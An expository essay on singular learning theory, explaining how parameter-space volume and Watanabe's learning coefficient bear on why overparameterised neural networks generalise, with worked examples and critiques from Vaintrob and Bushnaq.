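# Why neural networks generalise well: what singular learning theory explains and what it leaves open

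## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

A model generalises when it predicts accurately on data that wasn't used to fit it. Neural networks, the models behind today's image recognition and chatbots, generalise well, and statisticians have struggled to say why. Many networks have far more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data. According to the textbook view, a model this flexible should fit the noise in its training data as well as the pattern, and so predict poorly on new data. Since the late 1990s, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models of this kind. Its central idea is that settings of the adjustable numbers that fit the data equally well can take up very different amounts of the space of all settings. Researchers disagree about how much of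 neural networks' success this idea explains.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its training data are images with the correct labels. One standard collection, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and another 10,000 images that researchers hold out of training. The network's test accuracy is the share of these held-out images that it labels correctly, which estimates how well it would do on new images from the same source.

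The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. A network that always gives ten labels equal probability has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, and one that always gives the correct label a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss. It starts from random weights, then repeatedly computes which small change to each weight would reduce the loss and makes all those changes at once. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. Neither method uses the held-out images, so a low training loss does not guarantee a high test accuracy.

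*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) illustrates the puzzle by comparing a polynomial with a neural network. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points still has about 450,000 degrees of freedom after it passes through every point. It can take almost any shape between the points, so it should be expected to predict very badly. Yet a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, recognises new digits well. Extra parameters tend to make the polynomial's predictions worse but improve the network's.

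A model is called "overparameterised" if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. The label suits the image classifiers of the 2010s better than recent language models. The blog post *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025) compares the number of weights with the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. GPT-3 had slightly fewer than two tokens per weight, while the later Llama-3-8b had just under 2,000. Good generalisation is less puzzling in models with so many tokens per weight, but we still cannot tell from this ratio which function a network will compute on text it has not seen.

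### Networks that fit random labels

The classical explanation of generalisation rests on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a whole class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the main result in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the capacity of a class is small relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on the training data as on new data. One can then choose the function that fits the training data best and use its training error to estimate its error on new data. The nominal capacity of large networks is far too high for this guarantee to apply. But perhaps gradient descent only ever reaches a small part of what a network could express, so that its effective capacity is low. According to *the paper that killed deep learning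 theory* (2026), a retrospective on the period, theorists were cautiously optimistic that they would find some such measure of simplicity.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. One network, a small version of the Inception architecture, had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images with both the true and the random labels. On held-out images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes,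 a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is roughly 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment shows that ordinary training finds them.

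Test accuracy fell from 86% with the true labels to chance with random ones, although both runs used the same architecture, number of weights and training algorithm. Those three things alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that effective capacity cannot explain it either. If the functions that training can reach formed a simple class, training error on the random labels would have been high, and it was not. Regularisers, which engineers add to discourage overfitting, also explain little of the network's accuracy. With two of them, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the Inception network scored 89.05%, only about three points more than without them.

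The result rules out measures of complexity that depend only on the class of functions and on data-independent properties of the algorithm, but it still allows explanations that involve the data. Ten years later there is still no full explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an optimistic survey, describes the pieces of such a theory as only starting to emerge.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

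Capacity concerns which functions a network can express. Bayesian statistics also treats some of these functions as more probable than others before any data arrive. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights. The likelihood of a setting is the probability it gives the observed data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the learner's revised probabilities.

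Suppose a machine has three weights, each either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible settings. It takes two inputs, A and B. Its output for A is the first weight, and its output for B is the product of all three. The prior gives each setting probability 1/8, and a label matches the machine's output with probability 0.9. The only training example is input A with label 1. The likelihood is therefore 0.9 for the four settings whose first weight is 1, and 0.1 for the other four. The products of prior and likelihood add up to 0.5. Dividing each product by that total gives a posterior of 0.225 for each setting whose first weight is 1 and 0.025 for each of the others.

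The eight settings do not give eight different functions. A parameter-function map is the rule, fixed by the architecture, that assigns to each setting of the weights the input-output function it computes, and here the map has only three values:

| Output for A | Output for B | Settings | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
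| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The second and third functions fit the training example equally well, so the data don't favour either. The posterior still puts three times as much probability on the second, only because three settings produce it and one produces the third. The learner's expectation about B, an input it has never seen, comes from the prior and the parameter-function map.

In real networks, many settings of the weights also compute the same function, on a much larger scale. The mathematician Daniel Murfet mentions a simple case in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Many networks use a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the weights leading into such a unit are doubled and those leading out are halved, the network still computes the same function. Swapping two units within a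 layer, together with their connections, also changes nothing. Other redundancies, such as a unit whose output has no effect on later layers, exist only at some settings, and they make some functions occupy more room than others.

When weights are continuous, we can no longer count settings, so we measure their volume instead. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies an intermediate case, networks whose N weights can each be only +1 or −1. The volume of a region is then the number of settings in it, and dividing by 2 to the power N gives its probability under a uniform prior. For continuous weights, the usual prior draws each weight independently from a Gaussian centred on zero. The space of weights is unbounded and its geometric volume is infinite, so from here on the "volume" of a region means the prior probability inside it. The volume of the settings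 that compute a given function is the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior computes that function. These probabilities form a prior over functions.

### What a parameter costs

Bayesian statistics also has a rule for comparing whole models, and the rule looks fatal to large networks. The total of 0.5 in the example above is the probability that the machine gave to the data before seeing them, averaged over the prior. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood and prefer the model for which it is higher. Computing it exactly for a big model is hopeless, so they often use an approximation that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC. In the form that Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives,

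−log(marginal likelihood) ≈ nL + (d/2) log n,

where n is the number of data points, d the number of parameters and L the average loss at the best-fitting parameters. Lower is better. The first term rewards fit, and the second charges each parameter half the logarithm of n.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, explain where the penalty for parameters comes from. Suppose the loss around the best parameters is shaped like a bowl, curving upwards in every direction. As data accumulate, parameters slightly off the best become easier to reject, so the region that fits nearly as well as the best shrinks. Its width falls like 1/√n in each of the d directions, so its volume falls like n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of n^(−d/2) is (d/2) log n, which is the penalty. In the special case of a bowl, the penalty therefore measures the volume of this region.

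For the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, with d = 1,649,402 and n = 50,000, the formula gives a penalty of about 8.9 million. The network can improve on the fit of guessing evenly among the ten labels by at most 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. A model with no parameters that just guesses therefore scores far better than the network, and no network with more than about 21,000 weights could score better than guessing. Yet the network labels 86% of new images correctly.

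The derivation must fail somewhere. One weak point is that BIC is an approximation for large samples, and 50,000 images are not a large sample for a model with 1.6 million weights. The other is the assumption that the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best parameters. Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. He calls all other models singular, and these include neural networks.

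The effect appears in a much smaller singular model, which Drton and Plummer fitted to simulated data. The model is a mixture of two bell curves with three parameters, the two centres and the mixing proportion. On a scale where BIC's penalty is 3, one for each parameter, the measured penalty was 2.98 when the data really came from two separate curves. When the data came from a single curve, it was about 1.62, and the theory for singular models gives 1.5. Many parameter settings describe the same single curve. If the two centres coincide, the proportion can take any value, and if the proportion is zero, one of the centres can take any value. The best parameters therefore form lines that meet, and a much larger volume of parameters lies close to these lines than to the single lowest point of a bowl. Watanabe's general formula replaces d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, which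 can be far smaller.

### Two questions about generalisation

In 2023 Murfet, replying to Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory, separated two questions that people tend to conflate as the generalisation puzzle. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise well at all, when BIC and similar versions of Occam's razor seem to rule it out. The second is why neural networks, out of all overparameterised models, generalise well on the data that people care about. He thought that singular learning theory came close to settling the first question, but he did not think that it settled the second. Even on the first, he had reservations about the theory's reliance on unlimited data and on Bayesian learners instead of gradient descent.

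The machine with three weights illustrates the difference. The functions that fit occupy unequal volumes, so its prediction for B is not arbitrary despite its spare weights. That observation belongs to the first question. But those volumes favour the output 0 for B whatever the correct label is, so the machine generalises well only if that label is 0.

The second question, discussed in what follows, is why the functions that neural networks favour should suit real data. Zhang and colleagues' results give a practical example. They trained Inception, whose design exploits the layout of an image, and a plain network with three hidden layers and no such design. The plain network had slightly more weights (1,735,178), and both networks fitted all the true training labels, but the plain network's test accuracy was 52.39%, against Inception's 85.75%. Both are overparameterised and singular, so a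 general account of how such models can generalise does not explain the 33-point difference.

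## What the theorems prove about volume and prediction error

Watanabe's theorems use volume in place of BIC's parameter count. They apply to a Bayesian learner, which averages its predictions over the whole posterior rather than choosing one setting of the weights. They hold in the limit as the number of data points n goes to infinity.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Let w stand for a setting of the weights and L(w) for its expected loss on a new example from the source of the data. L₀ is the lowest value that L(w) reaches anywhere. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L₀ is then zero at the best weights and positive at all others. V(ε) is the prior probability of the settings whose excess loss is below ε. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that as ε goes to zero,

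V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c does not depend on ε. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε falls, and a lot of prior probability lies on settings nearly as good as the best.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with a uniform prior over the square where both lie between −1 and 1. Its excess loss is a² + b², a round bowl with its lowest point at the centre of the square. The settings with excess loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. The disc has area πε and the square has area 4, so V(ε) = πε/4. The exponent of ε is 1, half the number of weights, and V(ε) has no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

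If the excess loss is a²b² instead, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross that reaches all four sides of the square. Integrating gives V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| ε | V(ε) for a² + b² | V(ε) for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0079 |

At ε = 0.0001 the cross already has about 700 times the volume of the bowl, and the ratio keeps growing as ε falls.

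A very small neural network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output, a·tanh(bx), has a loss of the second kind. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to its input near zero. Suppose the correct output is always zero, apart from random noise. The network is then perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and elsewhere in the square its excess loss lies between two fixed multiples of a²b². These multiples do not affect λ, so the network has λ = 1/2, although BIC would count both of its weights.

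### Where the exponent comes from

In most models we cannot integrate the volume directly, because the best weights form a complicated set that crosses itself in many places. Watanabe gets round this with a theorem from algebraic geometry by Heisuke Hironaka, which shows that we can always find new coordinates u₁, u₂, … in which the excess loss near the best weights is a product of even powers of the coordinates. Changing coordinates stretches or squeezes volume, and the prior density times the stretching factor also becomes a product of powers, apart from a positive factor that does not affect λ or the multiplicity m. If uⱼ has the power 2kⱼ in the first product and hⱼ in the second, then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value together.

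The excess loss a²b² is already a product of even powers. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2, and m = 2. The bowl a² + b² is a sum, so it needs new coordinates. Setting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), and we can ignore the factor 1 + v² because it is never zero. A small rectangle in the new coordinates corresponds to a region with |u| times its area in the old ones. The coordinate u therefore has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same value we got from the disc.

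*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes an easier case that shows why λ replaces d/2. Suppose that near each of the best settings only d′ of the d directions change the network's predictions, and that the loss curves upwards in each of those. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d′/2) divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures, so λ = d′/2, half the number of directions that matter. If they all matter, this is BIC's d/2. The curvatures affect only the constant. In the limit that Watanabe studies, a direction of low curvature therefore adds as much to λ as a steep one, and only a direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing. This contrasts with an old idea in machine learning, that networks generalise well when training ends at a "flat" minimum, where the curvature is low. Where sets of best weights cross, we cannot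 simply count directions, and 2λ need not be a whole number.

Some free directions exist at almost every setting, such as the rescaling of weights around a unit described earlier. In the interview with Filan, Murfet calls this symmetry by itself a boring technicality. He is interested in how different regions of the space have different kinds of symmetry because the networks in them model the data differently. Such regions can have different exponents, which we can measure by restricting the volume to the neighbourhood of one setting. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) explains that if two regions contain equally good weights, the posterior increasingly favours the one with the smaller local learning coefficient as data accumulate.

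### From volume to prediction error

Watanabe calls minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood the free energy, a term from physics, and writes it Fₙ. For a setting w, the probability of n data points is about exp(−nL(w)), or exp(−nL₀) × exp(−nK(w)). The last factor is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where K(w) is well above it. Averaging it over the prior, as the marginal likelihood does, therefore gives roughly the volume V(1/n), apart from a constant. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm, we get

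Fₙ = nL₀ + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded on average as n grows. To make the step precise, one cuts the space of weights into thin slices of equal excess loss t, integrates exp(−nt) over the slices, and substitutes t = s/n. All the dependence on n then comes out in front of an integral over s.

The outline ignores that the learner sees only a finite sample from the source. Watanabe's full formula replaces L₀ with the training loss of the best weights, and its proof has to account for random fluctuations at every other setting. For a setting with excess loss t/n, the fluctuation in the total loss over n examples is of order √t, about as large as t itself when t is near 1. Noise of that size changes the constant but not λ or m. This is difficult to prove because the properly scaled fluctuation takes the form 0/0 at the best weights, but Hironaka's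 coordinates solve this problem too. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) derives the same expansion with a more probabilistic argument.

For the two-weight models, we can compare the formula with exact integrals, leaving out the noise. With n = 10,000, the penalty on top of nL₀ is 9.5 for the bowl, of which λ log n contributes 9.2. For the cross, the penalty is 3.0: λ log n contributes 4.6, the log log n term subtracts 2.2, and a constant and smaller corrections make up the rest. The lower-order terms are therefore substantial for the cross, even with 10,000 data points and two weights. *Programs as Singularities* also warns that these terms can matter, and treats λ as a starting point for the theory.

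The free energy leads to the prediction error through an identity that holds for any n. Dividing the marginal likelihood of n + 1 data points by that of the first n gives the probability that the learner assigns to the last point after seeing the others. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the learner's loss on the new point. So its expected loss after n examples is the expected value of Fₙ₊₁ minus that of Fₙ. The term nL₀ contributes L₀ to this difference, and λ log n contributes about λ/n:

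expected prediction loss ≈ L₀ + λ/n.

The subtraction is only a heuristic, because a bounded remainder could change by more than 1/n from one value of n to the next. Watanabe proves the formula separately, from the shape of the posterior. He also finds that the learner's loss on new data exceeds its loss on the training data by 2ν/n on average. The number ν, called the singular fluctuation, measures how much the probability assigned to the data varies across the settings in the posterior.

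The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1,649,402 weights and was trained on 50,000 images. If λ were d/2, the formula would give an excess loss of about 16.5, while a network that assigns equal probability to each of the ten labels has a loss of only 2.3. For an excess loss of 0.5, λ would have to be 25,000, about a thirty-third of d/2. The theorem allows λ to be that small but does not give its value for this network. It also does not guarantee that L₀ is small. If no setting of the weights predicts well, a low λ only means that the learner's loss quickly gets close to L₀, which is still high.

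The result also applies only to learners that average over the posterior. For a learner that picks the single most probable setting, or the one that fits the training data best, Murfet and colleagues give the excess loss as C/n, where C is the maximum of a certain random process. In a regular model C and λ both equal d/2, but in a singular model C is generally larger than λ. As a partial remedy, they trained small networks with three inputs and three outputs by gradient descent, then froze the early layers and averaged over the posterior of the last layer or two, at most 18 weights. This lowered the prediction error. Nobody can compute the full posterior average for a large network, and gradient descent does not approximate it by design. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem whether the same geometry predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

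### Why the prior drops out of the exponent

Suppose we change the prior so that its density near the best weights is everywhere between half and twice the old density. For small ε, the new V(ε) is then between half and twice the old V(ε). This changes the constant c but not the power of ε. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, writes λ as the limit of log V(ε)/log ε. A constant factor in V(ε) adds a fixed number to the numerator, while the denominator grows without limit in magnitude. So λ is the same for every prior whose density at the best weights is neither zero nor infinite.

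All Gaussian priors meet this condition. For the bowl a² + b², a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives a volume of about ε/2, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gives about ε/200. The exponent is 1 in both cases, and the free energies differ by log 100, about 4.6, regardless of the amount of data. Experiments with different Gaussian priors show that this constant difference can be far larger in a network with many weights.

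A prior that is zero at the best weights changes λ. If the prior density for the cross were proportional to |ab|, both coordinates would have h = 1, and λ would double to 1. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice because it does not depend on how the model is parametrised, is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2, the value BIC uses, so the advantage of a smaller λ is lost.

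### Networks whose learning coefficient is known

λ depends on the distribution that the data come from, so a network has a different λ for each function it might have to learn. Mathematicians can calculate it exactly for only a few kinds of network. The two-weight network above belongs to a family with one input, one output and H hidden units that apply tanh. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact λ for this family when the correct output is always zero. If H is a perfect square, λ is half its square root. A network with 10,000 hidden units has 20,000 weights and a λ of only 50, where BIC would use 10,000.

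Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper limit on λ for a much wider class of networks. A three-layer network here has one hidden layer between its inputs and outputs. The limit covers any number of inputs and outputs and most smooth functions in the hidden units, including swish, which is common in modern networks. Kurumadani describes the formula as a shopping rule. Each item pairs one output with one product of inputs, and its price is the number of factors in that product. For tanh, whose power series has only odd powers, the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the correct output is always zero, the budget is the number of weights leading into the hidden layer, and the shopper can buy at most as many items as there are weights leading out of it. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, and λ is at most half the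 number bought.

With one input and one output, there is one item for each odd number. The first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000, so a total of 10,000 allows exactly 100 items. The limit is half of that, 50, which matches the known value of λ. With more inputs, the limit can be higher than the true λ.

Watanabe (2026) examines whether singularities still matter in wide networks, using a larger network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. If the weights into the hidden layer are fixed at random values and only the million weights out of it are trained, the model is regular and λ is 500,000. If all two million weights are trained, Watanabe gives an upper limit on λ of about 13,737. However, that figure comes from a simplified formula for a hidden layer that grows while the number of inputs stays the same, and 10,000 hidden units are too few for the formula when there are 100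 inputs. Kurumadani's rule gives a weaker limit for the same network. The total of 1,000,000 covers 10,000 items that count as 1 each and 330,000 that count as 3 each, so λ is at most 170,000, half the number of items. This is about a third of the value with the first layer fixed, so training twice as many weights can still lower the prediction error of a Bayesian learner.

For networks without nonlinear units, exact values of λ are available at any depth. The simplest case is a product of two matrices. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) analyses this case as a way of filling in missing entries of a table. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows and 20 columns, its true rank is 2, and the model allows a rank of up to 10. The model then has 10,200 parameters,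 and the paper's formula gives λ = 1,090, whereas BIC would use 5,100.

Many practical networks use units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Nagayasu and Watanabe proved an upper limit on λ for deep networks of this kind, and Wang and Yang restate it. If a small network computes the correct function exactly, and the large network is at least as deep and as wide, then λ for the large network is at most half the number of parameters in the small one. Adding more weights to the large network does not raise this limit. The limit is of little use when no small network can compute the function.

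*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exponent λ for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. Researchers can use these exact values to check the sampling methods that estimate λ in large trained networks. No one has computed λ exactly for a working image classifier or language model.

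### What the theorems assume

Watanabe's theorems assume that the training examples are independent draws from a single source, and they describe the prediction error on further draws from that source. The weights must lie in a bounded region, so strictly speaking a Gaussian prior must have its far tails cut off. The log ratio between the probabilities that the best weights and other weights give to the data must also be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists this condition along with mild requirements on the prior. Units with a kink at zero are not analytic, though the definition of λ extends to losses made of analytic pieces.

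A further condition, relatively finite variance, controls the noise. The log ratio just described has an average equal to the excess loss K(w), and the condition requires the average of its square to be at most a fixed multiple of K(w). The noise then shrinks to zero as w approaches the best weights. The condition holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the source exactly, and it also holds for regular models. In other cases it can fail, and the free energy then follows a different formula. Presumably no setting of a network's weights reproduces exactly how a collection of photographs was labelled, so we cannot assume that the condition holds there.

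The most disputed assumption is that n goes to infinity while the network stays the same. Wang and Yang point out that the bounded remainder in the free energy comes with no guarantee at any particular n, and that Watanabe's arguments do not apply directly when there are many more parameters than data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the theorems hold once n is large enough, but argues that in a network with many weights the errors at finite n may be very large, perhaps even exponential in something like the number of weights.

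Part of Vaintrob's argument is that a singularity has to be exact. If we add a very shallow bowl to the cross, the excess loss becomes a²b² + 0.000001(a² + b²). The only best setting is now the centre, where the loss curves upwards in both directions, and λ is 1 instead of 1/2. Yet at ε = 0.0001 the volume is still about 0.056, almost unchanged. A learner with 10,000 examples behaves as if the model were singular, and the regular formula does not become accurate until n is around a trillion. The theorem gives the correct limit, but that limit is of no use for realistic amounts of data. Vaintrob expects small imperfections like this in most real losses, so only the symmetries built into the architecture would be exact.

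He concedes that a worst-case argument is weak by itself, since many approximations in physics work far better than their guarantees. He therefore gives two cases where he thinks this approximation fails. One is a network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). Physicists' methods for systems with many parts predict this network's free energy, and experiments agree. To a first approximation, every hidden unit contributes the same amount, as if its weights were drawn independently from a common distribution. No single singular point dominates, and the coefficient is an integral that can be irrational, whereas λ is always rational.

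The other case is the product of two matrices. Watanabe's theory predicts a low λ if the target matrix has components of exactly zero strength. This prediction requires n to be much larger than the inverse square of the weakest remaining component. In matrices from trained networks, the strengths decrease gradually, with no gap between strong and negligible components. Vaintrob reports that setting the weak components to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, although he omits most of the calculation.

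These examples count against using a single power law for V(ε) at realistic values of n, but not against the link between volume and Bayesian learning, which Vaintrob accepts and thinks researchers should study directly. How often the power law works in practice is a matter of opinion. In a footnote to *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 blog post, Lucius Bushnaq writes that the formulas "(maybe?)" seem to work for finite data much of the time.

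Wang and Yang prove a version for finite data. They keep the assumption of independent draws and bound the excess loss of a setting drawn from the posterior, with high probability. The bound is proportional to

(λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant)/n,

and the constant contains the prior. It need not be small. For the product of two matrices with d₁ rows, d₂ columns and a permitted rank of H, λ is at most H(d₁ + d₂)/2. The constant that they can guarantee grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. If it is really that large, the term with λ outweighs it only when n is exponential in H. In this example, at least, the guarantee does not dispose of Vaintrob's worry.

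### A bound for any amount of data

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) also presents an argument that doesn't use λ. It compares the Bayesian learner with any single network we choose, and doesn't require independent draws or a large n. The argument follows an older proof about learners that average over computer programs.

The learner receives inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, in any order and from any source. For each one it predicts a label, then sees the correct label and updates its posterior. We measure its loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2. Choose any setting of the weights, w*, and a tolerance ε. Now collect all the settings that agree with w* to within ε, meaning that on every possible input, the logarithm of the probability they give to each label differs from that of w* by at most ε. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior probability of this collection. If the collection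 holds a thousandth of the prior, C is about 10 bits. C is the description length of w*, the number of bits needed to specify that network to the given precision. The bound for n examples is

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + nε + C.

The proof has three steps.

1. By the identity used earlier, multiplying the probabilities that the learner gives to the correct labels, one after another, yields the marginal likelihood of all the labels. The learner's total loss is therefore minus the logarithm of that marginal likelihood.
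2. The marginal likelihood is an average over the whole prior, and every setting makes a contribution of zero or more. Leaving out all settings except those in the collection around w* can only make the average smaller.
3. Each setting in the collection gives every correct label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives all n labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them. The collection holds a share 2^(−C) of the prior. The marginal likelihood is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives to the labels. Taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

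The machine with three binary weights from the first section shows how this works. Its settings compute only three functions, so we can set ε to zero. Three of the eight settings output 1 for A and 0 for B, so if that function is correct, C = log₂(8/3), about 1.4 bits. The learner's total loss is then at most 1.4 bits more than that of a learner who knew the function from the start, however many examples there are and whatever their order. If the correct output is 1 for both inputs, only one setting in eight computes the function, and the limit rises to 3 bits.

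With continuous weights we need some tolerance ε, because specifying real numbers exactly could take infinitely many bits. A smaller ε lowers nε but raises C, and the bound holds for every ε, so we can choose the one that gives the tightest bound. The best ε gets smaller as the amount of data grows. If ε shrinks like 1/n, and the volume of the collection shrinks like a power of ε, then C grows like a multiple of log n, as the penalty in Watanabe's formula does. Bushnaq leaves open whether the volume behaves this way in practical networks.

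C is stricter than V(ε) because it counts only settings that agree with w* on every possible input, while V(ε) includes every setting whose excess loss is low on average over the source of the training data. Suppose a network learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs and then has to label indoor ones. Watanabe's theorems do not cover this change, but Bushnaq's bound does if w* works well on both kinds of photograph. Leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can make C smaller.

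The two quantities also measure agreement differently. Near the bottom of a bowl, a small change in the weights alters the log-probabilities in proportion to its size, but raises the average loss only in proportion to its square. The collection around w* therefore shrinks like ε^d rather than ε^(d/2). With ε = 1/n, the description length is about d log₂ n, twice the penalty in BIC. The doubling comes from dropping the assumption of a single source.

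The bound limits the total loss but does not restrict when the losses occur. All the extra errors could fall on the first indoor photographs, before the learner has seen enough of their labels to correct itself. The bound is also useful only if C is small compared with the number of examples. Bushnaq's labels have two values, but the same proof works for ten. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, guessing evenly among ten labels gives a total loss of about 166,000 bits. If C is larger than that for every network that predicts well, the bound does not guarantee that the learner predicts better than guessing.

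The value of C also depends on the prior. Bushnaq uses a uniform prior over a box for simplicity and notes that the proof works the same way for a Gaussian. In the two-weight bowl, widening a Gaussian prior from a standard deviation of 1 to 10 makes any small region around the centre about 100 times less probable, which adds 6.6 bits to the description length of the best network.

In Watanabe's formula, the same penalty appears in the bounded term of the free energy, since minus the logarithm of V(1/n) is λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log c, and the prior affects only c. Subtracting Fₙ from Fₙ₊₁ cancels this constant, which is why the prior is absent from λ/n. But the penalty has already added to the learner's errors on earlier examples, which Bushnaq's bound includes. The bound holds for every prior, including one that puts almost no probability near any network that predicts well. With such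 a prior, C is very large, and the learner may keep making bad predictions on any practical amount of data.

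## Why the theorems do not show that the starting guess is good

Some researchers have claimed that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise, a claim that goes beyond what Watanabe proved. They argue that functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space are simple, and that simple functions predict well. Critics accept the theorems but object that neither step follows from them.

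### The claim that volume explains generalisation

In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland (2023) argued that a network can change its effective number of parameters as it learns. For example, a network that does not need one of its units has more free directions and a smaller local learning coefficient λ.

The posterior then balances accuracy against λ. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes a loss with two valleys, a wide one and a narrow one that is slightly deeper. Suppose the wide valley has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and the narrow one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. If we leave out the smaller terms of Watanabe's formula, moving to the narrow valley lowers the loss term by 0.01n and raises the λ term by 45 log n. With 10,000 examples, the decrease is 100 and the increase is 414, so nearly all the posterior is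 in the wide valley. Above about 48,500 examples, most of it is in the narrow valley.

In a 2025 reply to a reader of the essay, Hoogland used this to explain why networks don't just fit noise. He wrote that simple solutions occupy more volume, so they are easier to find, and that they also generalise better. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* he compared λ to the length of a program, and said that the theory "solves in quotes" the generalisation problem for Bayesian learners on data from the same source as the training data.

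The calculation with the two valleys uses no notion of simplicity other than λ. To explain why networks label photographs well, we would also need to know that networks in regions with a low λ compute functions that are simple in some sense independent of λ, and that such functions label photographs correctly.

### From weights to functions

In a 2024 comment, Bushnaq described singular learning theory as a way to convert a prior over weights into a prior over functions. BIC penalises large models because it treats every setting of the weights as a separate hypothesis and spreads the prior evenly over them. A model with d weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32d) settings, so the correct one starts with almost no probability. But in a neural network, vast numbers of settings compute the same function, and their probabilities add up. Bushnaq said that spreading the prior too thinly and counting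 the hypotheses wrongly are two mistakes that more or less cancel.

The machine with three binary weights from the first section shows the effect. If we add ten weights that don't affect the output, the number of settings rises from 8 to 8,192, but the three functions keep their volumes of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. The extra weights do no harm, but they don't make those volumes suit the data any better.

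Bushnaq objects that the theory only removes a reason to expect large models to fail. It does not explain why a Gaussian over the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, should be a good starting guess about the world.

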